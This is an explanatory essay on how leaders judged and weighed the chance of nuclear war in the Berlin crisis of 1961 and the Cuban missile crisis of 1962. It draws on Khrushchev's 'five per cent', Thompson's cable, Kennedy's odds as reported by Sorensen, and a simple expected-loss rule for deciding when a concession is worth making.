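# How leaders weighed the chance of nuclear war in Cold War crises

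## What it means to weigh a small chance of nuclear war

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to the end of the 1980s. The United States led NATO, a military alliance with Canada and most of Western Europe, and the Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe. The two superpowers never went to war with each other, but several times their leaders had to treat nuclear war as possible within days or weeks: over Berlin in 1961, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, during the Middle East war of 1973 and, by some accounts, during a NATO exercise in 1983. In 1969 the danger was of nuclear war between the Soviet Union and China, two communist states that had fallen out. In most of these crises leaders thought nuclear war was unlikely, but they still had to decide how much to give up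 to make it less likely.

### The weapons, the expected dead and the path from a local clash

At the time of the Cuban crisis, the United States had far more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, count more than 25,500 American warheads in 1962, most of them for the battlefield, against about 3,350 Soviet ones. About 3,500 of the American warheads and perhaps 300 to 500 of the Soviet ones were ready to use on command. The American lead offered less protection than the ratio suggests. On 20 July 1961, President Kennedy and his National Security Council heard a secret briefing on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1963. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the briefers expected 48 to 71 million Americans to die outright. They estimated that after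 a month 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China.

Other official figures from the same year were higher. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that a full American attack would kill 108 million Soviet citizens, half the population, and 212 million people once China was included. Burr (2023) also reports a figure of roughly 600 million, which the former Pentagon planner Daniel Ellsberg said the Chiefs had given the White House in 1961, though the document has not been found. So one government's estimates of the same catastrophe, made within a year, differed by a factor of almost three. Some estimates were also too low by design. The officials who prepared one in 1969 admitted that they had counted deaths from blast but not from radiation or mass fires.

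A war on this scale would more likely grow out of something small, such as a firefight on a road to West Berlin, than begin with a decision to kill a hundred million people. West Berlin was the Western-held half of a city deep inside communist East Germany. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point between the two halves, and any tank commander there could have started the shooting. Nuclear weapons were close at hand if the fighting spread. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts the American stock in Europe at about 4,375, mostly tactical nuclear weapons (artillery shells, land mines and short-range missiles meant for the battlefield rather than the enemy's homeland).

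Alliance promises added further steps by which a crisis could escalate. In October 1962 Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, advised Kennedy's circle to destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Asked how the Soviets would respond, he thought they would knock out American missiles in Turkey, and that the NATO treaty would then require the United States to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen next, he said he hoped cooler heads would prevail. The American war plan of the time left few stopping points short of all-out nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, its first version was essentially a single huge nuclear attack on military sites, cities and industry in the Soviet Union and its communist allies, including China.

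### Four events that people call "nuclear war"

Escalation, the growth of a limited clash into a larger war, has stages, and people who quote odds from these crises often fail to make clear which stage they mean. Four events need separate names:

- A local clash: forces of the two sides shoot at each other in one place.
- A war between the superpowers: American and Soviet forces fight on a large scale, perhaps with conventional weapons only.
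- Any nuclear use: someone explodes at least one nuclear weapon, on orders or without them.
- A full nuclear exchange: both sides fire much of what they have at each other's homelands.

The chances of a local clash, a superpower war, the use of a nuclear weapon and a full nuclear exchange can differ widely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a local clash is 40 per cent, half of such clashes grow into a superpower war, half of those wars involve the use of a nuclear weapon, and half of those end in a full exchange. The four chances are then 40, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. Two advisers who agreed on all these figures could still put the risk at 40 per cent and 5 per cent, if one meant a local clash and the other a full exchange.

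A crisis does not have to go through the stages in order. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) distinguishes three routes to nuclear war: a crisis that leads straight to it, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. Norris thinks a nuclear war over Cuba would most likely have begun with Soviet troops firing tactical nuclear weapons at an American invasion force, before any wider war. Multiplying the chances of each stage gives too low an estimate if it leaves out such shortcuts.

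The literature does not always distinguish between war, nuclear war and full-scale nuclear war. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists in one table Kennedy's remark that the odds of the Soviets going to war over Cuba had seemed "between one out of three and even" and an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, up to one in a hundred, from his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Scouras labels the difference and argues in a note that a Soviet conventional attack would probably have gone nuclear anyway. He may be right, but reading Kennedy's odds as odds of nuclear war combines Kennedy's guess about war with Scouras's guess about escalation. The engineer Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for ease of exposition, while granting that a nuclear war could stay limited. But he argues that a probability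 of nuclear war is meaningless unless it specifies the period it covers. Unlike a one per cent chance in a single crisis, a one per cent chance every year for 85 years gives worse than even odds of escaping nuclear war.

### The break-even rule

Leaders had only subjective probabilities to go on, because they could not look up how often such crises end in nuclear war. A subjective probability is a personal degree of belief that something will happen, which a person may state as a number or reveal through words or choices. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the size of the harm gives the expected loss. The same calculation applies to bets. In the CIA article *Theorem for Prediction*, a raffle ticket pays $10 with a probability of 0.7, so a rational gambler would pay no more than $7 for it.

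In a crisis the thing for sale is a lower chance of war, and the price is a concession, something of value that a leader gives up, openly or in secret. Call the chance of war without the concession p0, the chance with it p1, the loss from war L and the cost of the concession c. A leader who refuses faces an expected loss of p0 × L. One who concedes faces p1 × L and has paid c as well. Conceding is the better choice when

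c < (p0 − p1) × L.

Suppose a concession would cut the chance of war from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and in a war the leader would lose 1,000 units of whatever he or she cares about. The expected loss from war falls from 50 units to 10, so the concession is worth making if the leader loses no more than 40 units by making it.

The value of a concession depends on how far it lowers the chance of war. A leader who can lower the chance only from 50 to 49 per cent should give up no more than 10 to do so. The value also depends on which event the percentages describe. If the 5 and the 1 are chances of a local clash, and only one clash in ten would lead to the loss of 1,000, the most a leader should give up falls from 40 to 4 (leaving aside the much smaller harm of the clash itself). Confusion about which event is meant could alone explain much of the apparent disagreement over whether a leader gave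 up too much.

The rule defines two opposite mistakes. Overweighting is giving an unlikely outcome more influence on a choice than its probability warrants, as when someone pays 100 for the cut that is worth 40. Neglect is treating an unlikely outcome as if its probability were zero, as when someone refuses to pay even 5 because war "is not going to happen". Psychologists have found that people systematically distort small probabilities. Both mistakes are different from being wrong about the odds, because a leader can badly misjudge the probability of war and still give that estimate the right weight.

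Scouras objects to multiplying the likelihood of nuclear war by its consequences, because the product hides the difference between a rare, enormous disaster and a frequent, smaller one. That is a good reason not to use a single number to rank nuclear war against nuclear terrorism. The objection has less force here, because both sides of the comparison involve the same disaster. The harder problem is measuring the stakes on a common scale. Someone has to decide how much a missile base or an ally's trust is worth compared with a hundred million deaths, and whether to count the enemy's dead.

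The rule also counts only the risk of war in the present crisis, and conceding now may raise later risks. An opponent who learns that threats work may threaten again. Suppose the concession in the example also raises the chance of an equally bad war in some later crisis from 2 to 4 per cent. That adds an expected loss of 20 and cuts the largest concession the rule justifies from 40 to 20. If it raised the later chance by more than four points, conceding would not be justified even if the concession itself involved no loss. An adviser can therefore accept every number about the present crisis and still oppose giving way. Conceding may also lower later risks, because an opponent humiliated by having to back down may rearm and come back. Nobody can observe the effect on later risks during the crisis, so it is easy to assume whatever fits one's existing beliefs.

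### Why the evidence is difficult

To apply the rule to a real decision, we need to know what the leader thought the chances were, and officials rarely wrote that down. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that foreign policy officials often avoid assessing uncertainty clearly, even when their decisions depend on it. His opening example is from February 1961, early in Kennedy's presidency, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cubans on the island and overthrow Fidel Castro, the operation now known as the Bay of Pigs. They thought the landing would probably succeed, but that ultimate success would require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Without either, they wrote, the Cuban army could eventually crush the beachhead. They concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

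David Gray, the officer who drafted the report, meant this as a warning, but Friedman describes how differently officials read it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said shortly after the invasion failed that he had understood the Chiefs to think the plan was unlikely to work. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had taken them to mean that it "should have accomplished the mission". The plan's supporters quoted the phrase in their briefings. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the invasion, and afterwards wondered why nobody had warned him. Fifteen years later, Gray told a historian that the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten, and that he was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. That number needs some caution because he gave it long after the landing had failed, when a low estimate looked better than a high one.

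American intelligence analysts had met the problem in March 1951, when they wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". The CIA's Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior State Department reader had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

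Kent drew up a table that tied phrases to numbers, but colleagues he called "poets" resisted it and he gave up hope of making it standard. Even in the table, the phrase for a small chance covered a wide range. "Almost certainly not" stood for 7 per cent, give or take 5, so it could mean anything from 2 to 12 per cent. For a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 20 at the low end of that range and 120 at the high end, and a leader who reads the phrase in an estimate does not know which he faces. Ordinary usage was looser still. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed readings of such phrases and found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about the others.

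Numbers are less ambiguous than words, but they can be wrong, and they can seem better founded than they are. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a test in which 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries made 63,130 judgments. Statements to which they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time, and those they put at 90 per cent were true 57 per cent of the time. Officials who answered in words did no better. These results do not mean that a leader's 10 per cent chance of nuclear war was really 32 per cent, because the officials were answering quick survey questions, mostly about current facts, and true statements were common among them, while nuclear wars are not common. The results are still a reason not to take a confident "it will not happen" at face value.

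An estimate of 50 per cent is hard to interpret because it does not show how much the person giving it knows. People say "fifty-fifty" of a coin they understand perfectly and of an election they have not followed. Friedman separates probability from confidence, meaning how sound a basis someone has for the estimate. Scouras notes that intuitive estimates of nuclear risk cluster around 1 per cent and 50 per cent, which suggests that people are choosing between "very unlikely" and "could go either way" more than estimating a precise probability. Officials can still use finer distinctions when given them. In Friedman's experiments with more than six hundred national security professionals, small changes in the stated odds changed participants' decisions, although many insisted that such changes would not.

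Motives may also affect what leaders and analysts say about risk. Leaders may hide their doubts to make a hard choice look obvious, and analysts may stay vague to escape blame. Friedman, who spoke with hundreds of practitioners, thinks such behaviour is uncommon in general but concentrated at the highest levels of government and punditry, where the presidents and party leaders in this study worked. During a crisis, a leader gains by making war look close if he wants the other side to back down, or remote if he wants to calm his own public. Afterwards, a leader who made concessions looks wiser the nearer war seems to have been.

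For that reason the date of an estimate matters as much as its size. A contemporaneous estimate is one recorded during the crisis, in minutes, tapes, cables or letters. A retrospective estimate is one made afterward, by someone who knows that war did not come. Kennedy gave his odds to an aide after the missile crisis had ended, and Bundy published his 26 years later. Knowing the outcome can make the danger look smaller, while later discoveries can make it look larger. Norris notes, for example, that McNamara did not believe in October 1962 that the warheads for the Soviet missiles had reached Cuba, when most of them had. Contemporaneous estimates avoid hindsight, but the people who voiced them were usually trying to win an argument at the time.

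When no usable estimate survives, one can try to infer it from what a leader did. If war would mean a loss of 1,000 and he gave up something worth 10, he must have thought the concession would lower the chance of war by at least one percentage point, provided that he was following the rule and had no other reason to concede. But asking whether he overweighted the danger means asking whether he followed the rule, so the answer requires evidence of his beliefs other than the concession itself.

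## Berlin, 1961: Khrushchev's five per cent

In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began threatening to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany. American, British and French troops were stationed in West Berlin, and crossed East German territory to get there, under rights dating from the German surrender of 1945. Khrushchev said a treaty would end those rights. West Berlin would become a "free city", and anyone travelling there would need East Germany's agreement. When he met Kennedy in Vienna in early June 1961, he demanded a settlement by December. Wettig (2011), in *Kulmination der Berlin-Krise (Herbst 1960 bis Herbst 1962)*, an edition of Khrushchev's secret talks and notes, argues that Khrushchev wanted to drive the Western powers out of the city, which would shake NATO and steady an East German regime that was losing its people to the West.

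A treaty could have led to war in a few steps. Once Khrushchev had signed it, East German guards might turn back a Western convoy, and the Western powers would have to give in or force their way through. Khrushchev told Warsaw Pact leaders that August that he doubted the West would use force, because doing so would surely mean war (Wilson Center, *Excerpts from Khrushchev's Comments at Conference of First Secretaries*, 1961). Kennedy went to Vienna believing that NATO could not credibly promise to defend West Berlin with conventional forces alone, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze. So both men thought a fight over the access roads could easily lead to nuclear war.

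### The conversation with Popovic

On 8 July 1961 Khrushchev met Koča Popovic, the foreign minister of Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Warsaw Pact. Two Soviet officials took notes, which Khrushchev never reviewed. The University of Maryland's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev and K. Popovic* (1961) is an English translation of those notes. In it Khrushchev gives a number for the chance of war, and Popovic questions it.

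Khrushchev expected common sense to win and put the chance of peace at 95 per cent. Popovic repeated the other 5 per cent back to him as the probability of war, and Khrushchev went on to discuss it as one, although in translation his own words ("five percent are for war") could be read as a remark about public opinion. He added that the chance of peace would be 99 per cent if John Foster Dulles were still alive. Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had been a fierce anti-communist who took disputes to the brink of war, but Khrushchev thought he had known when to stop. His example was an earlier confrontation over Syria, in which Turkey and the Soviet Union had moved towards war a step at a time. With two steps left, he said, Dulles "sounded the retreat".

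Kennedy, by contrast, was young, had won with a small majority and seemed to Khrushchev to have no opinions of his own. On these figures, four of the five percentage points came from the change of opponent and only one from the dispute itself. It was strange to press on for that reason, because if Kennedy was dangerous because nobody knew where he would stop, setting him a deadline was risky.

Popovic was not reassured. He thought the situation was more serious than in earlier crises, even if the chance of war was only 5 per cent, and he wanted Khrushchev to do everything possible to start negotiations. He asked why all this had to happen now. Khrushchev answered that sixteen years had passed since the end of the Second World War, and that if he waited any longer the West would conclude that firmness had worked.

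Khrushchev then lowered his estimate. He argued that Britain, France and West Germany would never agree to start a war because the Soviet Union would destroy them, and he called them "to some extent our hostages". He said that Hitler would not have gone to war if he had known he would have to shoot himself in a bunker, but that Western leaders knew how a nuclear war would end. He therefore put the chance of war at "not five percent, but even less". Popovic accepted much of this but still saw a "three or five percent danger". Khrushchev agreed at once. He said he could not rule out a clash and there was "a share of risk", but the Yugoslavs had also taken risks when they rose up in 1941, because they were convinced of their goal.

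Khrushchev's arguments are good reasons to think that no Western government would decide to start a nuclear war, but they do much less to rule out a war that begins with a convoy at a roadblock and two governments that have each promised not to back down. Khrushchev himself also pointed out a weakness in the hostage argument, which was that the Americans could start a war that would kill their allies rather than themselves.

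On 26 July, Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that Soviet losses in a war would "reach tens of millions", according to the University of Maryland's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). If the losses were 20 million, the number he gave Popovic for Soviet deaths in the Second World War, a 5 per cent chance of war meant an expected loss of a million Soviet lives, before counting anyone else's. If dropping the deadline would have cut that chance to 1 per cent, keeping it meant an expected 800,000 extra Soviet deaths, for the sake of a treaty that by his own account would change only the rules of access to one city.

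Khrushchev believed that waiting would make matters worse. He told Popovic that in three years West Germany would have an even stronger army and might have nuclear weapons. He also told McCloy that he had already "made a down payment" by announcing the treaty and would seem to be retreating under pressure if he did not sign it. He had created this second problem himself by making the threat in public.

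So Khrushchev still intended to sign after the party congress that autumn, most likely in November or December, and he expected the West to "swallow it". When Popovic asked whether Moscow could at least propose a date for talks, Khrushchev said he would offer one later.

### How far to trust the figure

Khrushchev had reasons to sound calm in front of Popovic, whose government was worried. He was due to address graduates of the Soviet military academies the same day, and the University of Maryland's *Summary of N.S. Khrushchev's Speech to Graduates* (1961) shows that he had planned to display Soviet strength "indirectly, not crudely". With Americans he had the opposite incentive. On 27 July, after reading Kennedy's speech announcing a military build-up, he told McCloy that he would "answer war with war" and that Kennedy would be the last American president. The University of Maryland's *Continuation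 of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) records that in the same conversation he also said he wanted to believe in Kennedy's good sense, and accepted an invitation to visit Wall Street, provided the United States did not start a war first.

Khrushchev's remarks to his own side are better evidence, and they agree with what he told Popovic. In comments he dictated on 1 August, reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Summary of Comments by N. S. Khrushchev* (1961), he said categorically that people with healthy minds would not fight over Berlin, but that he could give no guarantees about "crazy people". Three days later he told the Warsaw Pact leaders that he did not believe there would be war, but that a clash was possible and the United States had been steadier under Dulles. "Of course we're running a risk," he said, and he called the risk indispensable. At the same meeting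 he gave "fifty-fifty" odds that the West would impose an economic blockade on East Germany, and perhaps on the whole Eastern bloc.

The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali report that Khrushchev had given the Presidium, the top decision-making body of the Soviet Communist Party, a similar figure in May. Wettig includes a statement that Khrushchev made to the Presidium on 26 May, about a week before he met Kennedy in Vienna. If Fursenko and Naftali are right, Khrushchev did not invent the 5 per cent to soothe a visitor, and meeting Kennedy hardly changed his estimate.

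Khrushchev was estimating the chance of a war between the superpowers, and he seems to have thought that such a war would almost certainly be nuclear. He told McCloy so directly, and in his remarks of 1 August he reasoned that neither side would accept defeat without using everything it had. If we accept his view of escalation, his 5 per cent is close to an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. But he may not have meant the same thing throughout, because when Popovic pressed him he spoke of a clash "in the form of combat operations", which could have been much smaller.

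### Thompson's fifty-fifty

On 27 May, six weeks before the conversation with Popovic, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled Washington an estimate that looks ten times as high as Khrushchev's. The American mission in Berlin wanted to reject the Soviet demands outright. Thompson replied that this would probably lead to developments in which the chances of "war or ignominious Western retreat are close to 50-50" (National Security Archive, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1961).

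Thompson gave odds for war or a Western retreat, not for war alone, and his wording allows two readings. He may have meant that there was an even chance of one or the other, with the remaining half covering a Soviet retreat or a compromise. The chance of war alone could then be anything up to 50 per cent, and it would be 5 per cent, Khrushchev's number, if a Western retreat was nine times as likely as war. Or he may have meant that the crisis would end in either war or a Western retreat and that the two were equally likely, which would put the chance of war at 50 per cent. On either reading, the odds applied only if Washington took the completely negative line, and Thompson said only that this would "probably" lead to such a situation.

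Thompson was also arguing against a policy, so his reasoning deserves more weight than the odds he gave. He wrote that each side believed the other would not risk war over Berlin, so each would carry out its declared intentions, and the prestige of both the politicians and the armed forces would be at stake. By the time Khrushchev found that he had misjudged the Americans, Thompson thought, it would probably be too late for him to retreat. Khrushchev's confidence that the West would "swallow it" was what Thompson feared. According to Khrushchev, Thompson had warned him in person that there would be a war, and Khrushchev had replied that this would not stop him.

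Thompson wanted Kennedy to tell Khrushchev frankly that neither power could accept a humiliating defeat over Berlin, and to look for a formula that saved face on both sides while leaving the problem "on ice". He thought time favoured the United States, partly because the Soviet Union and China might split. In terms of the break-even rule, he was proposing a small concession that would remove a large part of the risk.

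### Kennedy's view and the Kaysen study

No reliable figure survives for how likely Kennedy thought nuclear war was in 1961. Some later accounts say he put the odds at one in five, but the attribution is too weak to rely on. GBH's *We'll Live in Peril says Kennedy* (1961) records that at a news conference that October he called Berlin "a very, very serious matter" and said that people were living in "the most dangerous time in the history of the human race". He had reason to stress the danger in public, because he was asking the country to pay for more troops.

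Kennedy's private questions are more revealing. At the secret briefing on nuclear attack on 20 July, he asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters. He was told about two weeks, and he instructed everyone present not to disclose even the subject of the meeting. The American Prospect (1994) took the question to be about fallout from an American attack on the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive later described the briefing as dealing with a Soviet attack, and the question makes at least as much sense on that reading. Days later Kennedy announced another $3.2 billion in defence spending, but he declined to declare a national emergency, which Acheson and Nitze had favoured.

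By September, Kennedy's staff were planning what to do if Berlin turned violent. Carl Kaysen, who worked for the National Security Council, thought the existing war plan, with its thousands of nuclear weapons, was unimaginably destructive. On 5 September he finished a study that proposed preparing a limited first strike on the handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Kaysen admitted the risks and uncertainties but believed that a limited attack would encourage the Soviets to spare American cities and weaken "the irrational urge for revenge".

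Kennedy's military representative, General Maxwell Taylor, gave him a summary on 19 September. That day Taylor also sent the Joint Chiefs questions that reflected Kennedy's concerns: whether an attack could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and how great the danger of a false alarm was. The next day General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, advised striking first if general nuclear war became inevitable. Kennedy did not comment on the advice, but he asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. He received the answer a week later: five to ten minutes if the missiles were fuelled and the crews on alert, and up to three hours if they were on routine standby.

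In October Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan as "far better than anything previously in existence". Burr takes this to mean that Lemnitzer tacitly rejected Kaysen's idea, leaving Kennedy with no military alternative to a massive attack.

Someone who put the chance of nuclear war at 5 per cent would have had good reason to ask the same questions, so these exchanges do not show that Kennedy thought it was likely. Burr, drawing on the journalist Fred Kaplan, thinks Kennedy was more interested in preventing the use of nuclear weapons than in the first-strike plan. Kaysen was trying to reduce the loss if war came. But, as the break-even rule implies, a president with a less terrible option may be readier to use it, so the probability of nuclear war can rise as the expected number of deaths in one falls.

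### What each side gave up

In August East Germany closed the border around West Berlin and began to build the Wall. Wettig attributes the haste to Khrushchev's fear that East Germany would collapse before he got his treaty. Khrushchev expected to reopen the border once he controlled the whole city. The Wall stopped the refugees without cutting Western access to West Berlin, and the Kennedy administration let it stand. In an October message, quoted in Fred Kempe's essay for the Atlantic Council, Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained that entry into Berlin, by which he meant the eastern half, was "not a vital interest" that would justify force. He acknowledged that this concession, in which East Germans had no say, allowed the Soviets to "isolate their unwilling subjects".

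On 17 October Khrushchev told the party congress that he would no longer insist on his 31 December deadline. According to a Soviet statement printed that month in l'Unità (1961), the Italian Communist newspaper, the date would matter less if the Western powers showed themselves willing to settle the German question, but Moscow still wanted a quick solution. Four days after Khrushchev's speech, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, publicly described America's nuclear superiority, with Kennedy's approval. Khrushchev already knew of some of that strength, but Gilpatric's speech came too late to explain why Khrushchev dropped the deadline.

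The risk of war may have persuaded Khrushchev to wait, and Burr has little doubt that he was uneasy about it. Wettig gives another reason, that East Germany could not have withstood a West German embargo. In August Khrushchev had put the chance of an economic blockade at one in two, ten times his figure for war, and had admitted that East Germany would collapse without help. He may have worried more about a blockade than about nuclear war. Because either danger could have been enough to make him wait, we cannot tell from his decision how much weight he gave to the 5 per cent.

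The confrontation at Checkpoint Charlie came ten days after the speech. East German border police had started demanding identity papers from Allied civilians driving into East Berlin. Lucius Clay, Kennedy's special representative in the city, sent armed escorts to push the cars through. The guards gave way for several days, until Khrushchev ordered his forces to match the Americans tank for tank. On the night of 27 October there were ten tanks on each side, less than a hundred yards apart. Clay told Kennedy by telephone that the matching numbers were evidence that the Soviets "don't intend to do anything". Kempe considers the Berlin crisis more dangerous than the Cuban one. Clay was probably right about Soviet intentions, given how quickly the tanks left, but a nervous crew could still have opened fire.

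Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who served as a private channel to Moscow. According to Kempe, the Soviet tanks began to withdraw the next morning and the American tanks followed half an hour later. Defense Media Network reports that one Soviet tank moved back five metres, an American tank did the same, and the others then left one by one. Afterwards the Americans stopped escorting civilians, and Clay no longer challenged East German authority at the crossing points. Robert Kennedy did not record the details of his talks with Bolshakov, but it is reasonable to infer from the order of events that the Americans ended the escorts in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal.

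By January 1962 the West was hoping for a "live-and-let-live" arrangement, according to Realtime 1960s' *Allies Seek "Live and Let Live" Arrangement in Berlin*. The Wall would stay, and the West would keep its access to West Berlin. Neither side would have to sign an agreement, so neither leader would have to back down formally.

### What Khrushchev could learn from it

Khrushchev had discussed with Popovic the gamble of signing the treaty and ending the West's rights of access, but he did neither. The absence of war in 1961 is therefore very weak evidence that his 5 per cent was right, and a gamble at those odds would end safely nineteen times out of twenty anyway.

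Khrushchev was drawing conclusions about Kennedy well before the crisis ended. On 4 August he told the Warsaw Pact leaders that the adversary had "proved to be less staunch" than he had expected, and that Kennedy had tried to frighten them and "then got scared himself". American acceptance of the Wall later that month gave him no reason to change his mind. But that autumn he also learned that threats alone would not get the Western powers out of West Berlin, and he still wanted them out. The protocol of a Presidium meeting on 1 July 1962, published by the University of Maryland, shows that he went through the timetable for sending nuclear missiles to Cuba and then turned to Soviet policy on West Berlin.

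## October 1962: the odds as Kennedy and his advisers saw them

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. Soviet officials assured Washington that they were doing nothing of the kind, and on 4 September Kennedy said publicly that "the gravest issues" would arise if such weapons appeared there. Six weeks later he learned that they had. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and McNamara (2002), in *Forty Years After 13 Days*, give most of the main dates:

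- 16 October (Tuesday): Bundy told Kennedy that a U-2 spy plane had photographed missile sites in Cuba. At first most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them.
- 18 October: New photographs pointed to sites for a second type of missile, with about twice the range of the first. The advisers compared an air strike with a naval blockade.
- 19 October: The CIA reported that two sites for the shorter-range missiles were already operational.
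- 21 October: General Walter Sweeney, who would have led the air strike, told Kennedy that he could not promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy decided to begin with a blockade.
- 22 October: Kennedy revealed the missiles on television and announced a "quarantine" of military shipments to Cuba. American nuclear forces soon went on their second-highest alert.
- 24 October: The quarantine took effect. Soviet ships with suspect cargo did not challenge it, but work on the missile sites went on.
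- 26 October: Khrushchev suggested in a private letter that the missiles could go if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.
- 27 October (Saturday): In a public letter, Khrushchev also demanded that American Jupiter missiles leave Turkey. A surface-to-air missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia. The Joint Chiefs recommended an air strike on 29 October and an invasion a week later. In the evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.
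- 28 October (Sunday): Moscow radio announced that Khrushchev would withdraw the missiles.

About fifteen officials advised Kennedy during the crisis. They became known as the ExComm, short for the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, and first met formally under that name on 23 October, according to Zelikow and May's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council*. Besides Bundy, McNamara, Rusk and Robert Kennedy, they included Maxwell Taylor, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the treasury secretary Douglas Dillon, Paul Nitze of the Pentagon, and Llewellyn Thompson, who was back from Moscow. Kennedy secretly taped many of their meetings, so we can compare their later accounts of what they had thought with what they said at the time.

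### Six estimates, all made afterwards

The well-known American estimates of the danger are all retrospective. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel and speechwriter, published the president's odds in his biography *Kennedy* (1965). McNamara described his fear in *Blundering into Disaster* (1986), and Bundy gave his odds in *Danger and Survival* (1988). *On the Brink* (1989), by Blight and Welch, records Dillon's denial of any real risk. Hellman's *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) presents these four together. Nitze's figure comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), and Milan's *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* reprints the passage. Taylor gave his view in interviews and articles in the early 1980s.

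| Who | Estimate | Event | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | "between one out of three and even" | The Soviets going to war | Sorensen, 1965, reporting what Kennedy said after the crisis |
| McNamara | No number; feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night" | His own death, presumably in a nuclear attack | His own book, 1986 |
| Bundy | One in 100 at most | Nuclear war | His own book, 1988 |
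| Dillon | No "real risk" | A nuclear exchange | *On the Brink*, 1989 |
| Taylor | No number; confident, and recalled no fear among his colleagues | Nuclear escalation | His own recollections, early 1980s |
| Nitze | One in ten | All-out war, as Ellsberg uses the figure | Ellsberg, 2017 |

Only three of the six gave numbers. Kennedy's estimate was 33 to 50 times Bundy's, but Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war. Bundy and Nitze seem to have had much the same event in mind, yet their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

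Nitze's estimate of a one in ten chance of all-out war is the least reliable of the numbers. Ellsberg published it 55 years after the crisis, when Nitze was dead, and it fits badly with Nitze's own account. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze recalled 25 years after the crisis that he and Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, had been confident that the Soviets would not "escalate in the face of our nuclear superiority". Both could be true if he was confident about the blockade but less so about an attack on Cuba. A planning paper of 18 October in his files warned that an air attack would almost inevitably grow into an invasion, that the Soviets might then strike bases in Turkey, and that it would be "very difficult to avoid an escalation into general nuclear war".

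McNamara recalled fearing, on a Saturday during the crisis, that he would die within the week, but someone can fear that while thinking it unlikely. He told the story on video in 1983 and repeated it afterwards. His memory for detail was imperfect. In 2002 he recalled 17 or 18 people at the meeting with General Sweeney on 21 October, most of them in favour of attacking. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), written at the time, list only four people besides the president. McNamara may have merged two meetings held on the same day. By 2002 he also knew of Soviet weapons in Cuba that he had not known about in 1962, so his later statement that the world escaped "by a hair's breadth" is poor evidence of what he believed during the crisis.

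Taylor's recollection is the easiest to check, because he told Kennedy on 18 October that one course under discussion could end in a nuclear exchange.

### Testing Kennedy's figure

We know Kennedy's odds only from Sorensen, who published them less than three years after the crisis, long before any of the others appeared. Sorensen knew Kennedy well, and there is no reason to think he invented the remark, but his accounts of the crisis are not always reliable. At a conference in 1987 he remembered the meeting on the evening of 27 October as "rancorous", with the supporters of an air strike increasingly vigorous. Bundy, who later transcribed that day's tapes, writes in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight 1987) that he heard no voice raised in anger, and Welch and Blight found that the supporters of military action had said rather little. Sorensen's biography also gave the impression that Kennedy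 would never back down over the missiles in Turkey, though on the tapes Kennedy leans towards trading them. Kennedy and Sorensen both had a reason to remember the odds as high, because a high chance of war made Kennedy's handling of the crisis look more impressive.

Later writers have changed what the figure refers to. Allison (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, describes it as Kennedy's estimate of the chance of "escalation to war", then describes a war that might have killed 100 million Americans and more than 100 million Russians. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to historians looking back, and mentions 100 million deaths in the same sentence. The figure began as one man's remark about whether the Soviets would fight, but a reader of the Gazette's sentence would take it for a scholarly estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

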